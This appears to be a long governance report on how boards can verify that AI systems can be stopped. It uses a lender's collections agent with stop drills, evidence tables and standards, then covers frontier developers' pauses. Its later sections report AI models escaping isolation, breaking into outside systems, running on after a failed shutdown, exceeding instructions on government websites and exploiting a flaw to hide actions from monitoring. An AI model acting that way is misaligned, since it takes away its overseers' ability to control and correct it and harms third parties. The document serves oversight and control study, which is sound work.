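She asks when the old program last dealt with a real borrower. He thinks it was before the agent went live, more than a year ago. The lender has changed its loan system since then. She asks whether the program still works with the new system, and he says it should, but that nobody has tried it.

"And if it doesn't work?"

"Then we'd probably leave the agent running while we looked into the problem."

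The lender has a working kill switch but probably wouldn't use it on a busy day. The technology chief answered honestly for the part he controls, but the fallback belongs to the head of collections, who wasn't in the room. If the chair had stopped after the first three answers, the minutes would have accurately recorded that staff tested the switch in May and that it worked within a minute.

The chair asks the head of collections to set a date for serving a tenth of the borrowers without the agent for a full working day. She asks internal audit to report the result directly to the committee. She leaves it to the managers to decide whether the lender should repair the old program, replace it or hire people.

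### Rituals and interference

The same questions will probably work less well the fourth time a committee asks them. By then the managers have prepared their answers, the chair reads the questions from a card, and the minutes record that members noted the replies. None of the eleven published lists includes evidence that companies handle AI faults better when their directors ask the listed questions.

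A longer list would probably make this worse. Atlassian, a software company, asks its teams to fill in a review form before they use AI in a new way. AICD reports that long, complicated forms were a barrier and that teams were more likely to complete a shorter, simpler one accurately. The lender's committee could likewise drop a question about a system once the answer has stayed the same for a year. It should keep the question about the last halt, because the lender should be running new drills, and each one should change the answer.

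Real events also help, since nobody can prepare for them far in advance. In 2024 a faulty software update caused IT outages around the world. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of the electronics company Logitech, says in McKinsey's panel discussion that he asked how to avoid the same thing at the two public companies where he is a director. His question led to a review of their crisis plans. When Anthropic suddenly withdrew Fable 5 in June, the lender's chair could have asked what the collections department would have done that evening if the agent had depended on that model.

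Asking routine questions does some harm if nobody acts on the answers, because a court may treat a bad answer as a warning that the directors ignored. Before the meeting ends, the committee should therefore record a responsible manager and a due date for each unsatisfactory answer.

The opposite danger is that directors start running the system. Gecht says the board should make sure that the company moves quickly enough to benefit, with clear limits where failure is unacceptable, but that its role "is not to manage AI." If a chair asks why the lender doesn't halt the agent every Saturday for a test, managers may take the question as an order and start doing so.

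Directors should ask about results and leave the methods to managers. The committee can ask how many borrowers went without a reply during the agent's last halt, and decide that 900 is too many. It shouldn't decide which collectors work that day or which program they use. This will sometimes be hard, especially for a director who used to run a technology department and can see what is wrong. If the number is still 900 after two or three meetings, the board can refuse to let the agent take on more borrowers, or replace the manager responsible.

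## What evidence a board can reasonably require

In July, the lender's audit committee had only the technology chief's word that staff had halted the agent within a minute in May. Delaware law may protect directors who rely on such a report in good faith, but the report could still be wrong. The committee has to decide what proof it wants and how much the company can reasonably supply.

### What each kind of evidence proves

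The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A manager's statement | What the manager believes | The manager may know only one part of the system |
| A policy | What staff are supposed to do | Staff may not have read it, or may be unable to follow it |
| A system inventory | Which systems the company knows about | It omits tools that nobody reported |
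| A configuration record | Who had permission to block the agent on a certain date | Settings change, and a permitted login may not work |
| A timed stop drill | Staff halted the agent that day, in that time | Managers may pick a quiet hour and grade themselves |
| A drill observed by internal audit | The same, with times that someone independent checked | The auditor may not know what else was still running |
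| Outside assurance | A qualified outsider tested a control and stated a conclusion | The test may cover another version, or only documents |
| A real incident | Staff stopped a fault that nobody had planned | They may have been lucky, and unnoticed faults leave no record |

Managers can produce a statement or a policy without anyone examining the agent. In its *Response to Consultation*, EthicAI, a British firm that sells AI assessments, describes a gap between what organisations attest to and what an assessor observes.

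An inventory can omit AI tools that employees adopt without permission. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across large economies, warned of this "shadow AI" in June 2026. The lender's internal auditors could look for missing systems by comparing the inventory with payments to software firms and with the accounts that can change loans.

The order in the table isn't strict. If an outside assessor read only the lender's policies, the certificate would be weaker evidence about the switch than a drill timed by the lender's own engineers. A director should find out what the assessor did before relying on the assessor's reputation.

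An agent's own explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence, however detailed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American company that writes a standard for AI agents, warns in its *Response to Consultation* that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. AIUC prefers records of what happened, such as the agent's tool calls, the permissions it used, human approvals and the results.

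A real halt is the best evidence of how people behave under pressure, so the lender should keep a record of every one. Meghji thinks any bank should be able to produce, on demand, a log of each time staff overrode, slowed or shut off a model, and why. An empty log is hard to interpret, because the agent may have worked perfectly or nobody may have noticed its faults.

All this evidence goes out of date. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a company to reassess a system, including a new model, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions and different monitoring. It generally favours retesting only what the change could have affected. If the lender's supplier replaced the language model in October, a September test of the block at the loan ledger would still be useful, because the block doesn't depend on the model. A September test of how quickly staff noticed bad offers would be much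 less useful, because the new model might make different mistakes.

### A stop drill for the lender

A stop drill is a planned exercise in which staff halt a system and record how long it takes. The lender's ten-minute test in May showed little more than that the switch worked. The next drill will therefore last a full working day, as the committee's chair asked, and staff will serve a tenth of the borrowers without the agent.

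The lender holds this drill on Wednesday 30 September, the day before many instalments fall due. Beforehand, engineers move a random tenth of borrowers to a second copy of the agent, which has its own account, message queue and helper agents. Staff can then halt that copy while the original serves everyone else.

Staff know that a drill will take place in September, but only the head of risk, one engineer and an internal auditor know the day. The head of risk can call off the drill if a real fault appears or if more than 100 borrowers are waiting for a reply.

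The drill also needs a fault, or it can't measure detection. The engineer makes up 200 borrowers and changes the second copy's instructions so that it offers them ten extra months, when lending policy allows three. No real borrower gets the wrong terms, though the finance department has to keep the made-up loans out of the accounts. The agent makes 30 of these offers an hour, below the 50 an hour that triggers the lender's automatic pause, so a person has to notice the fault. If nobody did, the daily limit of 200 offers would halt the agent after six hours and 40 minutes.

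Planting a fault carries some risk. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that when a large life insurer tested its AI agents, testers could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The lender's engineer should therefore try the fault first in an isolated copy that can't reach real loans.

During the drill, the internal auditor records when the first wrong offer goes out, when someone notices, when someone orders a halt, and when the last action reaches a connected system. The last of these times has to come from the loan ledger and the message service, not from the agent's log. To check whether queued jobs still run after the halt, the engineer also leaves 14 messages to made-up borrowers in the queue, due to go out at 10 a.m.

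After the halt, staff serve the real borrowers for eight hours without the agent. They also correct the wrong plans. The auditor knows exactly which accounts have wrong plans, so they can check whether staff found them all. The head of risk then decides whether to restart the agent.

### The result on one page

The audit committee receives this page in October:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
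| Detection | 30 minutes | 52 minutes (8.00 to 8.52) |
| Decision | 15 minutes | 11 minutes (order at 9.03) |
| Halting | 5 minutes | 2 minutes for loans, 57 minutes for messages |
| Time to stop | 50 minutes | 2 hours (last message at 10.00) |
| Jobs that ran after the halt | 0 | 14 messages |
| Borrowers answered the same day | 90% | 85% (357 of 420) |
| Wrong plans found and corrected | All 32 | 30 |
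| Restart | Head of risk approves in writing | Approved at 17.05, running at 17.25 |
| Open defects | | Halt doesn't hold queued messages (technology, due 14 October); old program rejects newer loans (collections, due 30 November); log omits some old loan terms (supplier, due 31 October) |
| Not tested | | Night shift, supplier's emergency line, all borrowers at once |

The technology chief could have truthfully told the committee that staff halted the agent in two minutes. But the message service kept sending messages already queued, so the last wrong one went out almost an hour after the order.

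The 85% figure also overstates the share of borrowers who would have had an answer if the whole agent had been off. The lender's old program gave 310 borrowers a two-week extension but rejected the other 110, whose loans were made after the lender changed its loan system. Six employees answered 47 of those by hand, and 63 borrowers got no reply that day. With the whole agent off, ten times as many borrowers would have written in to the same six employees. The program would have handled 3,100 borrowers and the employees 47, so about 75% of the 4,200 would have had an answer, leaving more than 1,000 without one.

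The last row matters because readers tend to assume that a drill covered whatever the report doesn't mention. It also gives the committee a list for the next drill, which could take place at night and include a call to the supplier.

### What a few drills can show

If the lender repairs these defects and then passes four drills in a row, the committee will still have only weak evidence that the switch is reliable.

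If a halt fails with probability *f* each time, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A switch that failed half the time would still pass four drills in one case out of 16, or about 6%. To find how high the failure rate could be, statisticians commonly look for the value of *f* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper limit:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

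| Drills with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 12 | 22% | 3 years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | Nearly 15 years |

After four clean drills, the lender should say that the drills alone can't rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the chance that the next halt will fail. The engineers may have good reasons to think the switch is much more reliable than that, such as its simple design, and the committee can ask for those reasons separately.

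Even these figures are optimistic if the drills resemble one another. Four halts on quiet Tuesday mornings, with the same duty manager, are weak evidence that the system could be halted on a Saturday night. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but 59 quarterly drills would take 15 years, and the lender's supplier may change the agent several times in that period.

The lender has to define failure before each drill that tests whether it can stop the AI system. Otherwise, managers may decide afterwards that 14 stray messages don't count as a failure. If one of four drills had failed, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 75%.

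A committee that demanded proof of a failure rate below 5% would therefore be asking for more than quarterly drills can provide. The drills are worth holding mainly because they reveal defects. The September drill revealed three, and the lender could start repairing them the next day without knowing how often a halt would fail.

### What to automate and what to rehearse

An automated test can produce far more than four results a year. Every night at three, a program could block a test agent's account, have the agent try to change a made-up loan and send a message, confirm that both attempts fail, and lift the block. After 59 nights without a failure, the upper limit on the block's failure rate would be just under 5%, and after a year without one it would be 0.8%. These figures would apply only to a block that a program orders at that hour, when little else is happening.

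The first response to an obvious fault is also suitable for automation, as with the lender's limit of 50 bad offers an hour. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, calls this kind of automated monitoring real-time failure detection. Its version can bring in a person instead of halting the agent.

People still have to handle faults that no limit catches, and they lose skill without practice. *The Warm Standby Problem* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes someone who hasn't done a task for months, gets an alert at 2 a.m. and opens a dashboard last used when the agent was deployed. A company that gives this person an override button has a procedure but doesn't know whether the person can carry it out.

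The same problem affects the fallback. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a plausible but hypothetical case in which a petrochemical plant keeps its safety equipment and written procedures for manual control, but its staff gradually lose the ability to run it for one to three days without AI. The lender's old program had a similar history.

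Automated tests can make a company overconfident by measuring only the easiest part to measure. Suppose the block works 99% of the time, but the duty manager fails to respond to one fault in five. The lender would then halt about 79% of faults that need a person. Raising the block's reliability to 99.9% would raise that share by less than one percentage point, while adding a deputy to the night rota might raise it a great deal.

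The lender should automate the block, the limits and the nightly test. It should rehearse whatever depends on judgement or on reaching someone, such as recognising an unclear fault, calling the supplier, serving borrowers another way and deciding whether to restart. Some rehearsals take only five minutes. For example, the head of risk could call the duty manager one night a month and ask them to log in to the control screen.

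### What AI standards require

Companies often answer questions about AI controls by naming a standard they follow. Boards are likely to hear about four standards, none of which commits a company to measuring how long it takes to stop an AI system.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American government's standards agency, covers stopping AI systems in an item called MANAGE 2.4. According to myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, the item calls for working mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results don't fit their intended use, where "supersede" means bypass. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the American privacy group EPIC, lists a related NIST suggestion to apply protocols, resources and metrics to decisions about deactivation.

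This suits stop capability quite well because it covers people and resources as well as the switch. But the company chooses the metrics, and NIST, which is now revising the framework, describes its suggestions as voluntary and not a checklist. A manager who says the lender "follows NIST" could therefore mean anything from running a full programme of drills to having a paragraph in a policy.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and reviews through which a company controls its use of AI. A company can pay an accredited body to certify that it conforms to the standard, which includes risk assessment, impact assessment and internal audits. NIST has matched its own call for an inventory of AI systems to the parts of the ISO draft on data, tools and computing resources. The standard doesn't set a time limit for stopping a system.

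The Institute of Internal Auditors' general standards for audit work, which took effect in January 2025, require auditors to gather relevant, reliable and sufficient information. Under the standards, information is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source. They include no specific test for an AI off switch, but they support having the lender's auditor take times from the ledger instead of accepting a manager's summary.

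AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is the most specific to agents. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that AIUC developed it with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. Outside auditors check a company's controls, and AIUC runs repeated technical tests and issues the certificate.

The version of 15 July 2026 requires outside specialists to test at least every three months whether an agent uses its tools to take unauthorised actions. Its requirements on halting are weaker. Letting users pause, stop or redirect the system is optional, and the plans for handling failures mention the ability to freeze a system only as an example. No control requires a timed test of a halt.

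AIUC advised the FSB that staff should be able to pause an agent, restrict it, revoke its access or move it to a safe state, and that the company should test whether these controls work. A lender whose supplier holds an AIUC-1 certificate should ask whether anyone has tested them, since the certificate alone doesn't show this.

### Certifying a company and testing a switch

An auditor who certifies a management system checks that a company assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, reviews its own work and corrects the problems it finds. The lender could pass this audit even if queued messages kept running after a halt, provided it had a sensible process for finding such defects. A smaller competitor with no certificate might have a stop switch that works every time.

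A certificate can still be useful to directors. The September drill showed what happened on one day. A good management system makes it more likely that the next drill takes place, someone repairs the queue by 14 October, and staff retest the halt after the supplier changes the agent. Ideally a board would have both, but if the lender can afford only one this year, it should choose the drill.

AIUC distinguishes certification, which shows that a company meets listed criteria, from assurance, which evaluates whether the controls on one deployed system, as the company has set it up, are well designed and work. AIUC wants the reviewer's conclusion to identify the system and its limits, the evidence, the important findings, the remaining risks, the person accountable and the changes that would require a new review.

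This distinction matters most with suppliers. The lender's supplier could hold an excellent certificate for its agent, but the assessor would never have seen the lender's loan ledger, where the lender places its most important block. AIUC, which acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance, says that relying on a few assessors or test methods could create "correlated false confidence", where many companies miss the same weakness.

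### What trading rules already require

Regulators have dealt with fast automated systems before, and their rules for trading firms go further than the AI standards do.

The US SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers that send orders to the market to review at least once a year whether their risk controls work. They must follow written procedures for the review and document it. Each year, the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

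A chief executive's signed certification is weak evidence because it is only a manager's statement. Its value depends on what the chief executive demands before signing. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, asks firms whether they test their controls and how they use the test to support the certification. FINRA has also found firms that failed to document the annual review, for instance by not listing the systems, controls and limits they had reviewed.

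Knight Capital reviewed its controls under this rule the year before its losses, so an annual review doesn't guarantee a working stop. If the lender's board wants a yearly certificate from its chief executive, it should also require the drill results and the list of open defects.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel only some of them. Britain has kept its own version of the regulation.

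Several other duties in the British version resemble parts of the lender's drill:

- Each year the firm tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy activity. The tests include twice the highest number of messages from the past six months.
- The firm tests its business continuity plans every year. These include a policy on using the kill function and another way to manage outstanding orders.
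- After a set number of repeated trades, the system disables itself until a designated employee switches it back on.
- The firm periodically tests whether people with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.
- The risk department writes a yearly validation report, internal audit reviews it if the firm has an internal audit department, senior managers approve it, and the firm corrects any deficiencies.

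The European Commission says firms should assess trading algorithms they bought as well as those they built. A self-assessment form from the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, has separate entries for kill functionality, stress testing and business continuity, so a firm can't cover all three with one general answer.

The lender could copy most of this, but its task is harder. A trading firm can cancel an order with a standard message, and the exchange has its own record of the result. An agent that stops mid-conversation may leave a borrower believing a promise that isn't recorded in any ledger. The European rules also require stress tests that don't affect live trading. That protects the market, but a separate test system may lack the shared account or forgotten queue that causes trouble in the live one. The lender can accept a little disruption, so it should stress-test the switch in a test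 system and also halt a small part of the live one.

### The limits of what a board can require

The lender's board can reasonably require every test record to include the date, the system version and the test conditions. It can also require managers to list every open defect, including those they have decided not to fix, with its owner and deadline. Internal audit, or an outsider the committee chooses, should have direct access to the logs, the staff and the system.

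The board can't require proof that the agent will always stop. Even 59 perfect drills would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 5%, and no drill tests for a fault that nobody has imagined. If directors insist on certainty, managers will probably give them a confident statement or a certificate, and either is weaker evidence than an honest report that lists defects.

This may seem too lenient for a system that could do very serious harm, but more tests wouldn't fix that. If the lender couldn't survive one failed halt, it should cap how many loans the agent can change in a day.

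Cost is a smaller obstacle than managers may suggest. At $10 an action, the agent would have done about $9,600 of work for a tenth of the borrowers in eight hours. The fallback preserved roughly 85% of that value, so the lender lost about $1,440. If planning and analysis took 80 hours at $60 an hour, the whole drill cost a little over $6,000. Four drills a year would cost about $25,000, compared with $800,000 for January's fault.

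Trading firms pay more. The SEC estimates that each broker spends about 160 hours a year, worth roughly $72,000, on the market access rule, plus $20,500 on outside hardware and software, according to *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. Full outside reviews of every AI system would cost the lender much more than its own drills, so it should buy them only for systems that could do the most damage or that its staff lack the skill or independence to test.

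Suppliers may object that their instructions and test results are trade secrets. An independent assessor can examine them under a confidentiality agreement and give the lender only the conclusion, and several customers could share the cost of one review. The lender also has information to protect, because a list of ways its halt can fail would help an attacker. AIUC-1 calls for restricted access to records of adversarial tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The lender could similarly limit the technical details to a few people and give the committee the one-page result. The minutes should still record that the committee saw the result and what it asked managers to repair.

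Smaller companies can do less, and regulators generally accept this. DIGIT reports that the FSB's 12 recommended practices for AI in finance, published in October 2026, are voluntary and allow a more proportionate approach for smaller organisations and lower-risk uses. A lender with 20 employees and no internal audit department could still run the nightly test, which needs only a short program. Twice a year, it could halt the agent for a morning and have its outside accountant, or a director who has no part in running the system, take the times from the ledger. If the lender can't spare anyone to answer borrowers that morning, it has no fallback for when the agent is stopped.

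## How boards of frontier AI developers handle stopping

The directors of a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, oversee a hazard that is also the company's product. The developer therefore can't halt its models without halting its business, whereas the lender can halt its collections agent and keep lending. Other companies may also depend on the developer's product around the clock.

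Withdrawing a popular model can itself do harm, because thousands of companies like the lender may lose their agents at once. Halting training hurts the developer by delaying its next model and most of the growth that investors expect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

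A developer's model can also be dangerous before it has any customers. The lender's agent could do nothing until the lender gave it a login, but a research model may have powerful tools, and sometimes a way to reach the internet, while it is still in training. So a developer's board has to ask about stopping experiments as well as products.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. This requirement gives directors some legal protection if they order an expensive pause, but it doesn't specify when they should order one.

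### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short voluntary agreement on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. **Internal controls.** Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They also try to prevent models from hacking or entering other systems.
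2. **An internal checking team.** It verifies that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that colleagues fix the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses independently whether the controls work.
4. **An independent board committee.** It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the faults.

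The lender's audit committee would find most of this familiar. The main difference is that the outside auditor would test safety controls instead of accounts.

The design's best feature is that the committee hears from several people who don't depend on one another. January's fault at the lender looked smaller at each step because every report passed through the managers below the board. A similar problem may have existed at OpenAI. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A checking team that reported to directors could have brought them such warnings without going through the executives.

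Outside evaluators can also find vulnerabilities that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several new ones. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A board committee that received their report should have asked for a second test.

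Supporters of the accord could point out that six rivals agreed on one structure without waiting for Congress. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the American vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

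The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Critics object that the companies are policing themselves, which Trump presented as a strength. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, have no deadline or penalty. A company could set up its committee in 2028, appoint the chief executive's friends to it and still say that it had kept its commitment. The accord borrows its structure from financial auditing, where stock exchanges define which directors count as independent and the PCAOB inspects the auditors. Under the accord, however, the developer would choose the evaluator, pay for the work and decide how much the evaluator could see. The committee's task of getting faults fixed also doesn't include the power to halt anything while the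 company fixes them.

Deutscher writes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, so the accord may change less than its signing ceremony suggested. OpenAI already had a safety committee of directors, but signing the accord doesn't prove that the other companies have one. A published charter would be better evidence if it named the committee's members, listed the reports they receive and stated whether they can stop a release. Even then, the committee may not reduce risk, since American banks that set up risk committees because the law required it became no safer.

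The accord could still have indirect legal effects. Investors could sue a developer that sold them shares while falsely telling them that an independent committee oversaw its safety controls. An auditor's report of a serious fault could also count as a warning to the committee's members.

### Who can block a release

The five signatories best known for their models have oversight bodies with very different powers. Nvidia also builds models but is not among the five because it is mainly a chipmaker. The table uses documents that the companies and state officials have published since 2023, though the companies often revise their policies.

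| Developer | Oversight body | Independence | Part in a release or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation's board | Its chair does not sit on the operating company's board | Can require safeguards, up to halting a release |
| Anthropic | Company board, with directors elected by a Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees have no financial stake in the company | Chief executive and a safety officer decide, then inform the board and trust before release |
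| Google | Committees of the board of Alphabet, its parent, and safety councils of executives | Two founders hold just over half of the votes | Executive councils review the safety evidence |
| Meta | Audit and risk committee of the board | Zuckerberg chairs the board and holds most of the votes | Managers decide |
| xAI | Board of SpaceX, its parent | Elon Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of the votes | Managers can shut a system down temporarily |

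OpenAI's committee has the clearest formal power. In the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, executives accept or reject the advice, and the committee oversees their decisions. Delaware's attorney general obtained stronger terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under those terms, the committee can halt a model's release even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend the operating company's board meetings and see the safety information that the directors receive. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

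It is much harder to tell whether the committee uses this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until the company had put safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of releases the committee had delayed, though there may be good reasons to keep the details of a model's dangers secret.

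Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive, but it cannot stop a system directly. Its power over the board might restrain a chief executive who expected to answer for a bad decision later. It would do little at the time of a release, when the trustees' main right is to know about the decision. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

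At Google, Meta and xAI, a few people can outvote all the other shareholders. An independent committee could still demand information, record its objections and resign in public. But if a committee wanted to halt a Meta model and Zuckerberg disagreed, he could replace the committee's members at the next election of directors.

OpenAI's history suggests that even formal control may not be enough. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. The dispute wasn't about halting a particular model, but a board can't block a release that it learns about afterwards,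 and it may be unable to enforce its decisions without the staff's support.

### OpenAI's two pauses

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI has since paused work on its most capable models twice.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Axios described it as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI pointed to the July break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

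The *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has reduced the risks sufficiently. For a model at the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, including training, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had a good reason, since the old rules had not prevented the break-in. But a company that rewrites a limit just as its model approaches it may also loosen that limit, so the directors should have compared the two versions and asked which of Astra's restrictions would change.

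The safety committee also needed to know who was checking the model. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, the committee should have heard about any reorganisation of the team before it happened.

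The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It followed the escape of the research model that reached the internet and kept running for two and a half hours after the automatic shutdown failed. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) therefore presented the pause alongside those incidents, but TechSpot reports that OpenAI linked the pause to the 20 September escape in its incident report.

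Most of OpenAI's business continued while training was on hold. Customers could still use the released models, and on 29 September OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched products including a new personal assistant. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI later resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced systems.

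During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training without internet access. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. Testing the repairs by attacking them was a much stronger basis for a restart than a manager's assurance, although OpenAI designed and judged the test itself.

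### What the directors did

Neither BNN Bloomberg nor Condon mentions OpenAI's directors having a role in the September pause, and both attribute the decisions to the company. Executives probably made the decisions and the safety committee oversaw them, since that is the normal arrangement under the *Preparedness Framework*. The committee's oversight could have ranged from questioning the executives every day to receiving a summary in October.

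No board could have met in time to stop the escape, but the pause lasted eleven days, long enough for a committee to meet more than once, read the test results and question an outside evaluator before training restarted. The lender leaves restarts to its head of risk. At a frontier developer, nearly every executive gains from resuming training, so the independent directors are the natural choice to approve it.

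Most directors can't judge whether engineers have sealed a research environment, but they can require evidence from people who can. They might ask whether the shutdown mechanism that failed now works, who tried to defeat the repairs, which flaws remain unfixed, and whether the evaluators agree with the decision to resume.

Developers could disclose more about how they handle pauses without helping attackers. After each pause, a company could publish who ordered it, when the board committee learned of it, who approved the restart and whether any director objected. OpenAI has published more difficult facts than these, and has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

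### What a pause costs

OpenAI says that pausing set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org. A pause leaves expensive computers partly idle and lets rivals catch up, though the developer loses less if staff use the time and computers for safety tests. Investors had not obviously lost interest during the September pause, when OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

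A developer might wait too long to stop a system because it bears only part of the harm from continuing. Suppose a pause costs $400 million, and continuing with a real fault would do $4 billion of harm. Most of that harm falls on other companies, and the developer expects to pay only $800 million of it. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault exceeds the stop threshold, which is the cost of stopping divided by the harm it would avoid. That threshold is 10% when all the harm is counted, but 50% when the developer counts only what it expects to pay.

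| Who pauses | Cost to the developer | Threshold counting only its own losses | Threshold counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $400 million | 50% | 10% |
| All its main rivals too | $100 million | 12.5% | 2.5% |

If the chance of a real fault is 20%, continuing is better for the developer, but pausing is better once the harm to everyone is counted. This is the main argument for independent directors with a duty to the public. OpenAI's directors, who are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests on safety questions, should be counting the harm to everyone.

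The second row shows why developers want their rivals to accept the same limits. If all of them pause, each falls behind less, so even a selfish company will stop sooner. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It hasn't settled where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass. Rivals that privately agree to delay their products may break competition law, so they would probably need the government's help.

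A developer can also change what happens when nobody is sure that a training run is safe to continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them.

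A safety case shifts the burden of proof from the person who wants to halt a model, who bears it under an ordinary stop rule, to the person who wants to continue. That person must show that the risk is acceptable, and the run stops if the argument fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages (research, use by its own staff, and use by customers), and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews could be useful to a board committee because each gives it a document to challenge and a natural time to say no.

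The developer writes its own safety case, and OpenAI says it is still working towards a full one. Even a well-written case could be wrong, because new models can behave in ways nobody anticipated. The committee should pay an outside evaluator to look for flaws in the argument, and should ask what observation during training would invalidate it.

### Stopping a released model

Halting a training run mainly harms the developer, but withdrawing a released model also harms the customers who use it, some of whom may run hospitals or power companies.

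| What the developer stops | Who loses access | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Its researchers | Saved copies of the partly trained model |
| Use by its own staff | Employees | Models already released to customers |
| A hosted model | Customers and the people they serve | Actions that customers' agents have already taken |
| Downloads of a model | New users | Every copy that people have already made |

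A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can refuse all customer requests, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that research settings differ from the ones where customers use released models, so a board can't assume that a switch that works in one will work in the other. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, stops only research jobs.

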